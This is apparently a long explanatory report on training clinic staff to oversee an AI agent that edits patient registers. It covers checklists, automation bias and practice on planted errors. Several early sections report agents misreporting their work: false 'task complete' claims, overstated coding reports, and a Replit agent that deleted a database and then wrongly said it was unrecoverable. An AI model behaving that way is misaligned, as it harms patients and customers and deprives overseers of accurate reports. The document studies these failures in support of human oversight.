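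About 80% of the damage came from a few edits that each caused a loss of at least ten percentage points, while other rounds were nearly perfect. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the strongest ones mostly left it in place and introduced errors, which are harder to notice. Tasks that involved splitting and merging were among the hardest.

These results overstate the risk for a patient register in some ways. An agent that writes a single phone number cannot garble the rest of the file, and the models did better on highly structured material such as code. Models have also improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%, and stronger models have come out since. But for care plans and other free text, an overseer should compare the whole text before and after the change, even if the last ten edits were flawless.

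### Checking the entry instead of the agent's report

An agent usually ends a task with a short report, which is the quickest way to review the work but is least informative when something has gone wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for cases in which an agent reports that it has finished but the state of the system contradicts the report. On AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among the types of agent that explicitly signal completion.

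*Experience Rot* (2026) studied agents that relied on experience from before a tool changed. Of 348 failed runs in which the agents had complete documentation, 347 ended with a report that the task was done. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that judging four leading systems by their replies alone would have overstated their success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one of their cases, the agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply was fine, as were the types and order of its actions, but the customer ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

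Reports by coding agents go wrong in similar ways. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent had to ensure that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all got the same indexes, structures that speed up searches. Its tests passed and it reported that all tasks were complete, but in some cases the program stopped before creating the indexes.

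An agent can check its work and still wrongly report success. *Incident-Arena* (2026) altered a repair task so that an outside process restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs the agent reported that it had solved the problem, each time after making a test entry that succeeded in the moment before the fault returned. On the normal version of the task, all 17 repairs worked and all 17 reports were correct.

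An agent's report can also be too pessimistic. IT Brew recounts that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025 and then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

Overseers should therefore compare the stored entry with its source and the change log, and use the agent's report only as a hint about where to look. For Erik Holm's address, that means opening the form he sent in, the file that now has the new address, and the log of what the agent changed in the register at that time. The form shows what the entry should be and whose it is. The log shows whether the change went through, whether it went through twice, and what else changed with it.

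Overseers need both comparisons. The change log will correctly record that the agent wrote a new address in the wrong Erik's file, and nothing in that line will look odd. The form won't show that the agent also reset his language. The source must be the current version of the document that has authority over the entry. If another system can overwrite the entry, as the laboratory's might, the overseer should check it again a day later.

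The best evidence for reading the stored entry comes from agents. In one part of *Experience Rot*, agents wrote entries in a way that the tool no longer supported. The agent read the entry back in 97 runs and succeeded in 94 of them, because it could still correct the mistake. It failed in 183 of the 184 runs in which it did not read the entry back. The agents chose whether to read back, so the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Reading back works when the stored entry visibly differs from the request, but for a bad merge it would only confirm that the merge had taken place.

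People find it hard to set aside a convincing account, as in the Microsoft Research studies, and AI systems have the same weakness when they act as judges. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, AI judges treated longer and more complex action sequences as evidence of success. One option is to show overseers the source and the stored entry before the agent's explanation.

Opening a form, a file and a log takes most people longer than the half minute per change that the clinics could spare when reviewers had to approve everything. The rule therefore suits merges, allergy changes and a random sample of the rest.

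### What instruction alone achieves

A trainer could explain the eight errors and the rule in a morning, and a checklist could help overseers remember them afterwards. It is less certain whether the explanation would change how overseers work. The closest evidence comes from doctors who used a chatbot for diagnosis after a course in AI literacy.

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the doctors saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the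 six cases.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed advice did no harm on the three cases without errors, the loss on the other three averaged about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

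Automation bias persisted after 20 hours of instruction, but the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it cannot show how much the instruction helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The trial also had no group without AI. Good advice presumably raised the first group's scores, and the second group lacked that help on three cases, so some of the gap could have remained even if doctors had ignored every flawed recommendation.

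The course taught critical evaluation in general, while the planted errors were specific clinical mistakes. Overseers usually have an easier comparison to make, because they can check a phone number against the patient's form, whereas no document settles a difficult diagnosis in that way. A course on particular errors and the evidence that reveals them might therefore work better, but nobody appears to have tested one.

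A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested cues meant to help doctors at the moment of decision. In the trial, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light, averaged from three AI models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

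Because both groups had taken AI training, the gain came on top of whatever the training had achieved. The trial combined the two cues, so we can't tell which of them worked. My guess is the light, since nobody can tell from a general accuracy figure which three cases to doubt. The clinics could do something equivalent by having several other models rate each merge and showing the overseer the result. That could backfire when the models make the same mistake. The two Anna Bergs look like an easy match, and a green light beside their merge would probably make an overseer less likely to open the old files.

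Trainers can teach overseers the agent's general accuracy figure, which is more useful when it comes from the overseers' own register. An overseer who knows that the agent gets one merge in 30 wrong and one phone number in 500 has a reason to spend time on merges.

Doctors and students may also not notice when AI has led them astray. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then had them diagnose a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, improving for 65 students and getting worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than the remaining students did. They could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. All the students heard the lecture, so its effect is unknown here as well.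 The result is a reason not to judge a course by whether overseers say afterwards that they feel able to resist bad advice.

### Knowing the work and knowing AI

A clinic network with limited training time has to decide whether to teach overseers more about patient records or more about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared two groups that differed in both subject knowledge and knowledge of AI. One was 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, whose education includes military decision-making and the use of AI. The other was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

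All participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then got a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see all the features they needed, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of these rounds. The cadets' advantage therefore looks more like better judgment than general suspicion of the AI, although people may also have kept their first answer because they were confident in it.

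The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the groups differed in many ways. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at recognising aircraft, with 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, with an estimated chance of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice.

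Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their adjusted analysis gives little support for either AI knowledge or task skill alone as the explanation. Something else about the cadets may matter more, such as habits of checking or the expectation that they will one day make such decisions for real.

Experience with the work only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions, and that protection may take a long time to develop. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews, moderately experienced radiologists did little better than novices when the suggestion was wrong. The moderately experienced group's share of correct ratings fell from 81.3% to 24.8% in those cases.

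Even so, most rows of the table require knowledge of the register. Somebody has to know that the referral rule changed in May, that a guardian must confirm a child's address, and that relatives often share a phone. Knowing how a language model works helps little with any of that. Overseers do need to know a few things about AI agents: an agent may report success after a failure, may handle the same request differently on another day, and may accept a patient's confident claim without checking it.

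An experienced records clerk could quickly learn what agent errors look like, while a newcomer who is good with AI tools might need months to learn the register. I would therefore choose overseers who have done the work by hand and keep the AI part of the course short. That would leave more time for practice, because trusting a false report from an agent may affect people more than being told that such reports can be false.

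## Checklists for reviewing changes

An overseer may learn in training that a guardian must confirm a child's new address, and a week later forget to look for the confirmation. The usual remedy is a checklist, a short list of checks that a person completes each time they do a particular job.

Checklists mainly help people remember. According to *Does Order Matter?* (2026), a study of code review, reviewing often demands more working memory than reviewers have. An overseer comparing two patient files already has to keep names, dates and numbers in mind, and a checklist means they don't also have to remember eight kinds of agent error.

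A checklist also sets the order of the checks, so it can require overseers to open the files before they read the agent's reasons for a merge.

A checklist item can be worded so that it is hard to answer without evidence. For example, a reviewer can tick "identity checked" from memory but has to open both files to write down the last four digits of both insurance numbers. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much look-ups help an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. People may be better than an AI model at spotting implausible figures, but most wrong phone numbers look plausible.

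Checklists fail when people tick items without looking, which is easy if an item requires only a tick, or when the list is so long that people stop reading it properly. A list may also narrow attention to what is on it, so that an overseer who completes it feels finished even though the agent made a mistake nobody thought to list. An experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022) is somewhat reassuring, because code reviewers who saw a comment pointing out one bug did not then overlook bugs of other types. But a list that people must complete probably steers attention more strongly than a single comment does.

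### Working from a list or confirming with it

Some people work through a checklist item by item, doing what each one requires before reading the next. Others do the job from memory, then pause and go through the list to confirm that they have missed nothing.

Working step by step suits people who are new to a job, and jobs where a skipped step would be hard to notice afterwards. It can get in the way of someone who knows the work well. Confirming is quicker, but people who take a step every day can easily believe they took it today when they didn't.

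Overseers should probably follow a checklist step by step when reviewing merges. The agent did the merging, so overseers have no finished work of their own to confirm, and most of the evidence is in documents they have not yet opened. A confirmation list fits better at the end of a batch. For instance, after reviewing a sample of phone number updates, an overseer could pause to confirm that they opened the patient's form for each one.

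### Surgical checklists

The best-known evidence on checklists comes from operating theatres, where teams use them to confirm that safety steps have been done. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, before and after the hospitals adopted a 19-item list from the World Health Organization. Staff paused to go through the items aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the theatre. Complications fell from 11.0% of the 3,733 patients treated before the change to 7.0% of the 3,955 treated afterwards, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

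The researchers also recorded six safety steps. Staff completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the change and 56.7% after it. They confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation aloud in 54.4% of cases before and 92.3% after. Of these results, this one is closest to an overseer's work. But the steps cannot explain the whole gain. One hospital already completed all six for 94.1% of patients, and that figure barely changed, but its complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings introduced with the list may have helped there, or staff may have taken more care because they knew about the study. Some of the fall could also be chance.

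*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined the adoption of such lists across a whole province, where the health ministry had made hospitals report publicly how often they used them. It compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals over three months before adoption with 106,370 over three months after it. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a halving like the one in the eight hospitals.

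About 61% of the Ontario patients had day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight hospitals, and low-risk patients have less to gain. This difference is probably only part of the explanation, because deaths did not fall significantly among Ontario's emergency patients either (from 4.51% to 4.12%). Ontario's complication figures also came from administrative data, which can miss complications, whereas the eight hospitals had trained data collectors.

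Teaching also differed between the eight hospitals and Ontario. At each of the eight, a local investigator led the project, learned where practice fell short and adapted the list to the way staff worked. Staff then had lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the lead researchers supplied a video, held a teleconference and visited in person. In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special intervention or educational programme, but the province required no formal team training and hospitals introduced the list in different ways. Urbach and colleagues point out that, apart from the original study, the studies that found a large effect had combined the list with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checks.

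Ontario's staff may also not have used the list as intended, although the hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* covers an editorial that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote on the study. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, staff completed the list in full for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients with a full list and did not fall for those with a partial one. But staff are more likely to finish a list when an operation is going smoothly, so much of that gap probably reflects which patients got a full list.

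The eight-hospital result may also overstate the checklist's benefit. The study had no comparison group, and hospitals with disappointing results are less likely to publish them. But clinicians writing for Longwoods, one of whom had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, were troubled by the Ontario study's method and conclusions and feared that publishing it would harm patients.

Later research has not settled the dispute. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American programme that combined the checklist with team training, monitoring and coaching. Deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0%, although infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 before-and-after or cohort studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of which assigned the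 checklist at random.

The clinics could easily repeat Ontario's experience by making a list mandatory and collecting near-perfect completion figures. Careful teaching could plausibly explain the better results elsewhere, but no study has isolated its effect.

### Lists for finding errors in documents and code

An overseer uses a checklist to find somebody else's mistakes, which is closer to software inspection than to an operating team's use of a list to make sure it completes its own tasks. In software inspection, several reviewers search a document for faults and then pool what they find. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, objected that reviewers search unsystematically whether they read unguided or use a checklist. As an alternative, they tested assigning each reviewer a different scenario, a procedure for finding one class of fault.

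Experiments on checklists have had mixed results. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports that two groups of researchers, one of them led by Porter, found no significant difference in the number of faults found by reviewers with a checklist and reviewers without guidance. In an experiment with undergraduates, however, those using a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms. The evidence on scenarios is also mixed. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which scenarios beat checklists and others in which explicit strategies brought no benefit. A network with several overseers could still try scenarios by having one overseer look only for merged records of two different people and another look only for details that merges have dropped.

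Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues also ran a trial with 67 developers at an outsourcing company in India. Each developer reviewed three code changes that contained 22 defects in total. One group had no guidance, a second had an 18-item checklist beside the code, and a third had a guided version of the checklist. In the guided version, the software presented the items one at a time, highlighted the relevant code and required an answer before moving on. The table shows the average share of defects that each group found.

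| Code change | No guidance | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3 defects | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large A, 9 defects | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large B, 10 defects | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Average time for all three | 51 minutes | 52 minutes | 82 minutes |

All three groups did badly, and the overall differences could be due to chance. Most of the developers were new to code review, and 39 of them had already worked more than eight hours that day. The results hint that a guided list helps with a small change and a plain list with a complex one. Wurzel Gonçalves told the research magazine Horizons that a guided list does not help in a complex task because it limits each reviewer's own approach. Experienced reviewers seem to vary their approach. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), which observed reviewers others recommended as excellent,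 describes their strategies as opportunistic.

Most merges resemble the small change because they involve two files and a handful of questions. A care plan that an agent has rewritten is more like a large change, so a plain list beside the text may work better than a fixed sequence.

Braz and colleagues tested whether a checklist adds anything once people know what to look for. They asked 150 people, most of them professional developers, to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. It wrote passwords into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. One group got no special instructions, and another was told to look for security flaws. The other two groups got the same instruction plus a checklist, either a seven-item list tailored to this code or a general 22-item list that the researchers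 had shortened from a published one with 78 items.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security flaws | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with 22 items | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with 7 items | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

The instruction made a large difference, but the lists had no significant effect, even though the software warned participants about any items they had left open. One reason may be that a list cannot supply missing knowledge. An item about weak encryption, for example, is of little use to a reviewer who does not know that MD5 is weak. Most participants who overlooked the outdated method despite the instruction blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

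A register item such as "Does closing this referral follow the rules?" has the same defect, because an overseer who doesn't know about the change in May will answer yes. The item should direct the overseer to open the rule in force on that day.

The experiment also shows how much reviewers overlook when nobody tells them what kind of error to expect. The clinics may get much of the benefit by telling overseers, before a batch of merges, to look for two people with the same name. But the detection figures cover only the two flaws, so they don't show whether the instruction also made people more willing to object to sound code. And a volunteer doing one online review can remember an instruction far more easily than an overseer can over several months, which is when a list should be most useful.

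### Checking what an AI system wrote

The closest evidence on reviewing AI output, such as Microsoft Research's comparison of a checklist with a flowchart, is about the material reviewers have in front of them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studies a task closer to checking a register. Participants checked values that an AI system had filled in for fixed fields, some of them known to be wrong. They worked with the full source document, with passages a search tool had picked from it, or with an AI-written explanation of whether the source supported the value. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They also decided quickly with the explanation, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. Long answers could make this worse.

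Each item on the checklist should link to the source, preferably to the right line of it. For example, the box for a new phone number could open the patient's form at the phone field. A summary from the agent, or from a second AI system, should not count as the evidence. The search tool can pick the wrong passage, so the overseer should be able to open the whole form with one click.

### A checklist for one merge

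Suppose the agent proposes to merge the two Anna Berg records and needs an overseer's approval. The checklist for this decision should be short. Braz and colleagues cite advice to keep a checklist to one page, and Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues recommend items that require a specific answer, concern relevant issues and state what they apply to. The checklist below has five items.

| Item | Evidence to open | Error it catches | Error it cannot catch |
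|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the last four digits of the insurance number in each file | Both files, side by side | Two people with the same name and birth date | A number that a clerk once typed into the wrong file |
| Name one more detail that links the files, apart from name and birth date | The latest registration form from each clinic | A match based on name and birth date alone | A detail that someone wrote down wrongly on the form |
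| Look for anything that rules out a single person | Visits, blood groups and operations in both files | Two people whose insurance numbers match by mistake | Two people whose short files happen not to conflict |
| Compare every allergy, medicine and open referral with the preview | Both files and the preview of the merged file | An allergy that the merge would drop, or an old value that would replace a newer one | An allergy missing from both files |
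| After the merge, read what the register stored | The stored file and the change log | A failed merge that the agent reported as done, or an unrequested change | A merge of the wrong two people |

In the Berg case, the overseer opens both files and writes down two different numbers. The files could still belong to one patient, because a patient who changes insurer may get a new number. The registration forms then show different addresses and phone numbers, so the overseer cannot name another detail that links the files. They reject the merge without checking the remaining items, and only afterwards read the agent's note that it compared "name, birth date and clinic history".

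If overseers had to reject every merge of files with different insurance numbers, they would also reject correct merges for patients who had changed insurer. Such a patient would keep two files, and a doctor might open the one that doesn't list an allergy. Different insurance numbers should therefore prompt a closer look, and the overseer should decide on all the evidence.

Most items add evidence that the agent's note leaves out. An item such as "Are you sure that this is one person?" would add none, so it might only lower the overseer's threshold, like a general warning.

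Reviewers using the list will not find duplicate files that the agent never proposed to merge. Somebody has to search the register for likely duplicates from time to time and compare the results with the agent's proposals. The list also has no item covering the rule for merging. If the clinics change that rule, somebody has to change the list as well.

Going through all five items might take three minutes. If 60 of the agent's 1,000 daily changes are merges, reviewing the merges would take three hours a day. Using all five items on every change would take 50 hours. The checklist for phone numbers therefore has to be a single item, and the obvious choice is reading the number on the patient's form.

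Overseers who see an answer first might agree with it without checking, so the clinics could make the checks more independent. The overseer could type in the phone number from the form before the screen shows the agent's version, and the software would compare the two. For the riskiest merges, a second overseer could look up both insurance numbers without seeing what a colleague had written.

### Teaching the list

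A manager could hand out this list by emailing the table and adding five compulsory boxes to the approval screen. Overseers would have to fill in the boxes before approving a merge, but some would soon learn what to type without doing the checks. Newer overseers might not know what to do when a form is missing or when two insurance numbers differ for a good reason.

Training would start with the clinics' own mistakes, much as the eight hospitals began with their own shortcomings. The trainer could collect the wrong merges from the past few months and ask overseers which checklist item, if any, would have caught each one. This gives overseers a reason for every item and may reveal a common error that the list misses.

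The overseers should then try the list on old merges, and the trainer should rewrite whatever confuses them. For example, "Name one more detail that links the files" may seem clear to the person who wrote it, but an overseer might answer "same clinic", which thousands of patients share. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested their checklist this way. Three developers assessed it, then the researchers improved it and repeated the process with three others.

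Next, the trainer works through the Berg merge aloud and explains what each checklist item would miss. Hearing that a clerk may have typed a number into the wrong file should make an overseer less likely to stop at the first match. The overseers then do a merge themselves while the trainer watches which documents they open, before moving on to practice cases with planted errors.

The trainer can also ask questions that the list does not answer, such as what to do if one clinic has no registration form on file or if the preview shows two different doses of the same medicine. An overseer who has only read the list may pick the answer that lets them finish. Training should make clear who to ask in such cases and that leaving a merge undecided for a day is acceptable.

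Completion figures won't show whether any of this worked, as Ontario's suggest, so it is better to measure whether overseers open the evidence. The register's software can record which files and forms an overseer opened before approving a merge, and the trainer can compare that record with the answers in the boxes. Overseers tend to start ticking boxes out of habit over time, so the comparison is worth repeating. If several overseers fill in the second item without opening the registration forms, the trainer should first check how long the forms take to load.

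## Supervised practice on planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that a trainer puts among the changes under review. Overseers who practise on planted errors can approve a bad merge of patient records without harming a patient. The trainer knows the right answer to every case and can show overseers at once what they missed. On the live register, a wrong merge may stay hidden for months, and the overseer who approved it may never hear about it.

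### How the practice works

The clinics first need a practice copy of the register. It should run the same software as the real one, hold invented patients and have no connection to the laboratory or any other outside system. *The Impact of Electronic Health Record–Based Simulation During Intern Boot Camp* (Miller, Scholl and colleagues, 2021) describes such a copy at an Oregon university hospital, where new doctors used it to learn to navigate intensive care records. It kept each doctor's own screen settings, and the researchers moved the dates in every case forward so that the records looked current. Overseers need current dates too, because if every entry is two years old, a trainee can't learn to be suspicious of a phone number from an old letter.

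The trainer then loads a batch of changes by the agent, some correct and some wrong. Each change needs everything an overseer would have at work, including the patient's form, the earlier files, the change log and the agent's report. For example, if the agent has put one Erik Holm's new address in another Erik Holm's file, the form must show the right birth date, the log must contain an ordinary-looking line, and the report must be worded as confidently as usual. The clinics' own past mistakes, with the names changed, work best, because a trainer who invents errors may make them too easy.

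The trainee reviews each change, then approves it, rejects it or refers it to someone else, and names the evidence that led to the decision. This shows whether a trainee rejected a bad merge for a good reason or only because the last three merges were fine and an error seemed due.

When a trainee approves a wrong merge, the trainer immediately opens the two registration forms and points to the different addresses, because just saying the merge was wrong teaches little. Trainees need the same kind of feedback when they reject a correct change, or they may learn to object to everything that looks odd.

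The cases get harder as the trainee improves. Airport security staff learn to read X-ray images in a similar way, with software that asks for a verdict on a bag and then shows the weapon they missed. The psychologist Adrian Schwaninger and colleagues, who developed one such program in Zurich that gradually raises the difficulty, identified three things that make a prohibited item harder to recognise: an unusual angle, other objects lying over it, and clutter in the rest of the bag. Screeners' gains may not carry over to a register, because they learn to recognise shapes and a wrong phone number looks just like a right one. But a trainer can still grade the difficulty. A mistaken merge of two patients' records becomes harder to catch if the patients have more details in common, the decisive document is further away, or the error is surrounded by correct changes to the same file.

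After the practice copy, the trainee reviews live changes beside an experienced overseer, and works alone only after passing a test.

Some clinicians already recommend parts of this method. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises training doctors with deliberately wrong AI recommendations and having them assess the patient before they see the AI's recommendation. The article does not test this advice.

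### Practice in simulated patient records

In *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues* (Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues, 2014), 116 doctors in training reviewed the record of a fictional intensive care patient. It contained 14 safety issues, such as an antibiotic dose unsuited to the patient's kidney function. Each doctor had ten minutes with the record and then presented the case to a member of the research team. Immediately afterwards, the two went through what the doctor had missed and looked at the screens that held the information. On average, doctors found about 39% of the issues at the first attempt.

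Twenty-five of them reviewed a second invented patient with different problems, in most cases more than four weeks later. Their average rose from about 40% to just over 63%. Among first-time participants, 21% noticed the unsuitable antibiotic dose, compared with 48% of those on their second case.

The doctors had also gained experience on the ward in the meantime, but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because those on their second case averaged 62%, while the most senior trainees averaged 49% on their first. Nobody repeated the exercise without the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from knowing that the record would be full of problems. The score also counted only the issues that doctors found, so a doctor who had become suspicious of everything would have scored well too.

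Stephenson and colleagues found that the doctors with the lowest first scores improved most, but chance produces the same pattern, because people who were unlucky the first time tend to do better the second.

Training in a copy of a live chemotherapy ordering system had a similar result. According to *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors*, clinicians were vulnerable to nearly half of the identified safety risks about a year and a half after the system went live. Practice reduced this to just over a quarter, which is still a lot of risk in chemotherapy ordering.

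The exercise in Oregon changed which screens new doctors used. They had an hour of guided review, then 20 minutes alone with a new patient's record, followed by a group discussion of what it contained. Of these doctors, 73% used all ten of the most common screens, compared with 45% of earlier trainees who had not had the session. About half of the group answered a survey six months later. They reported that they still used the screens the trainers had recommended but had partly returned to the ones the trainers had advised against. Overseers may likewise find it easier to start opening the patient's form than to stop reading the agent's report first.

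Little other evidence of this kind exists. *The electronic health record as a teaching and learning tool*, a review of doctors' training, found only four studies that used simulated records, one of them about choosing diagnosis codes. None of the exercises described here included an AI agent, so the doctors did not have to find errors in work that an agent had convincingly described as correct.

### The Berlin experiments

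Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have studied that problem with simpler automation. They had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The system kept oxygen, pressure and other values in range by itself, but parts of it sometimes failed. An automated aid then raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two small side tasks, including recording a value every minute.

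The simulation has much in common with a patient register. In both, the aid is usually right, the evidence against it is hidden until someone opens it, and other work competes for attention.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment with 23 students who had all learned to find faults by hand. The researchers told every student that the diagnostic aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told these students after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, the aid caught all ten.

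The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for the tenth or thirteenth fault and misdiagnosed the last.

| What happened in the test | Students only told that the aid could fail | Students who had met missing alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

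A warning alone did little to help students when the aid first failed to raise an alarm, but practice with such failures helped a great deal. Trained students also checked the system more often while the aid was silent, at about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14 for the others. By the second missing alarm the other students had caught up, presumably because they had just experienced a failure themselves. Students seem to learn roughly the same thing from one real failure as from practice, but with practice the first failure an overseer meets is harmless.

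The practice did not help students catch the wrong diagnosis. Students who followed it had opened on average 49% of the relevant readings for earlier diagnoses, compared with 89% for those who caught it. Training with missing alarms did not change how thoroughly students checked diagnoses, and students who missed a silent fault were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor more closely when the aid gave no alert. The students evidently learned which of the aid's functions to distrust. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function.

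In the clinics, a proposal to merge the two Anna Bergs is equivalent to a wrong diagnosis, and the agent's failure to record a new allergy mentioned on a form is equivalent to a missing alarm. An overseer who has practised only on bad merges will probably examine merges more closely but still not look for unrecorded allergies.

The groups were very small. The figures of 80% and 18% fit 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11, and the students had known the simulation for only two days. The difference at the first missing alarm is hard to attribute to chance, but the percentages are unlikely to be the same elsewhere. The 74% is just as uncertain, since only about 21% of students followed a wrong diagnosis in another experiment by the same researchers.

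### How long one bad experience lasts

A larger experiment tested whether the effect persists after a run of correct advice. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it, and *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) gave a fuller account. Each of the 88 students practiced for about four hours without the aid and had to pass a 45-minute test the next day to continue. In the experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis for the first fault. After that, it gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, and then a wrong one.

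Nine of the 44 students (20.4%) who had not seen a wrong diagnosis before followed this one, compared with two of the 44 (4.5%) who had. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even as their trust returned, those who had met the early failure went on opening 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among the others. People can therefore regain trust in an agent without checking it less, at least over two hours of work. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real jobs such habits develop over months and years, which a laboratory cannot reproduce.

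Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis did so even though they had opened everything. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four of the five could not recall them correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, although the screen had shown a much lower value. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". In another of their experiments, students who caught a wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, and those who missed it did not slow down.

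A trainer can detect this problem by occasionally stopping the practice after a decision, hiding the files and asking what the two insurance numbers were. Records of which files an overseer opened would not show it. Trainees who often can't answer need to slow down and compare the numbers, and opening more documents won't help them.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier studies and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that experts are prone to both problems. These conclusions may seem to conflict with those of the Berlin experiments, in which Manzey also took part.

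The claim that training cannot prevent these errors mostly fits the results if "prevent" means to eliminate them. After practice with missing alarms, 18% of students still missed the next one, and two students followed a second wrong diagnosis after meeting the first. Doctors in Pakistan lost 14 points to flawed advice even after a 20-hour course. But a clinic network would be too pessimistic if it concluded that training is pointless. In the 88-student experiment, meeting one wrong diagnosis cut the rate of following a later one from about one in five to about one in 22. Manzey and colleagues suggest using experience of failures in training.

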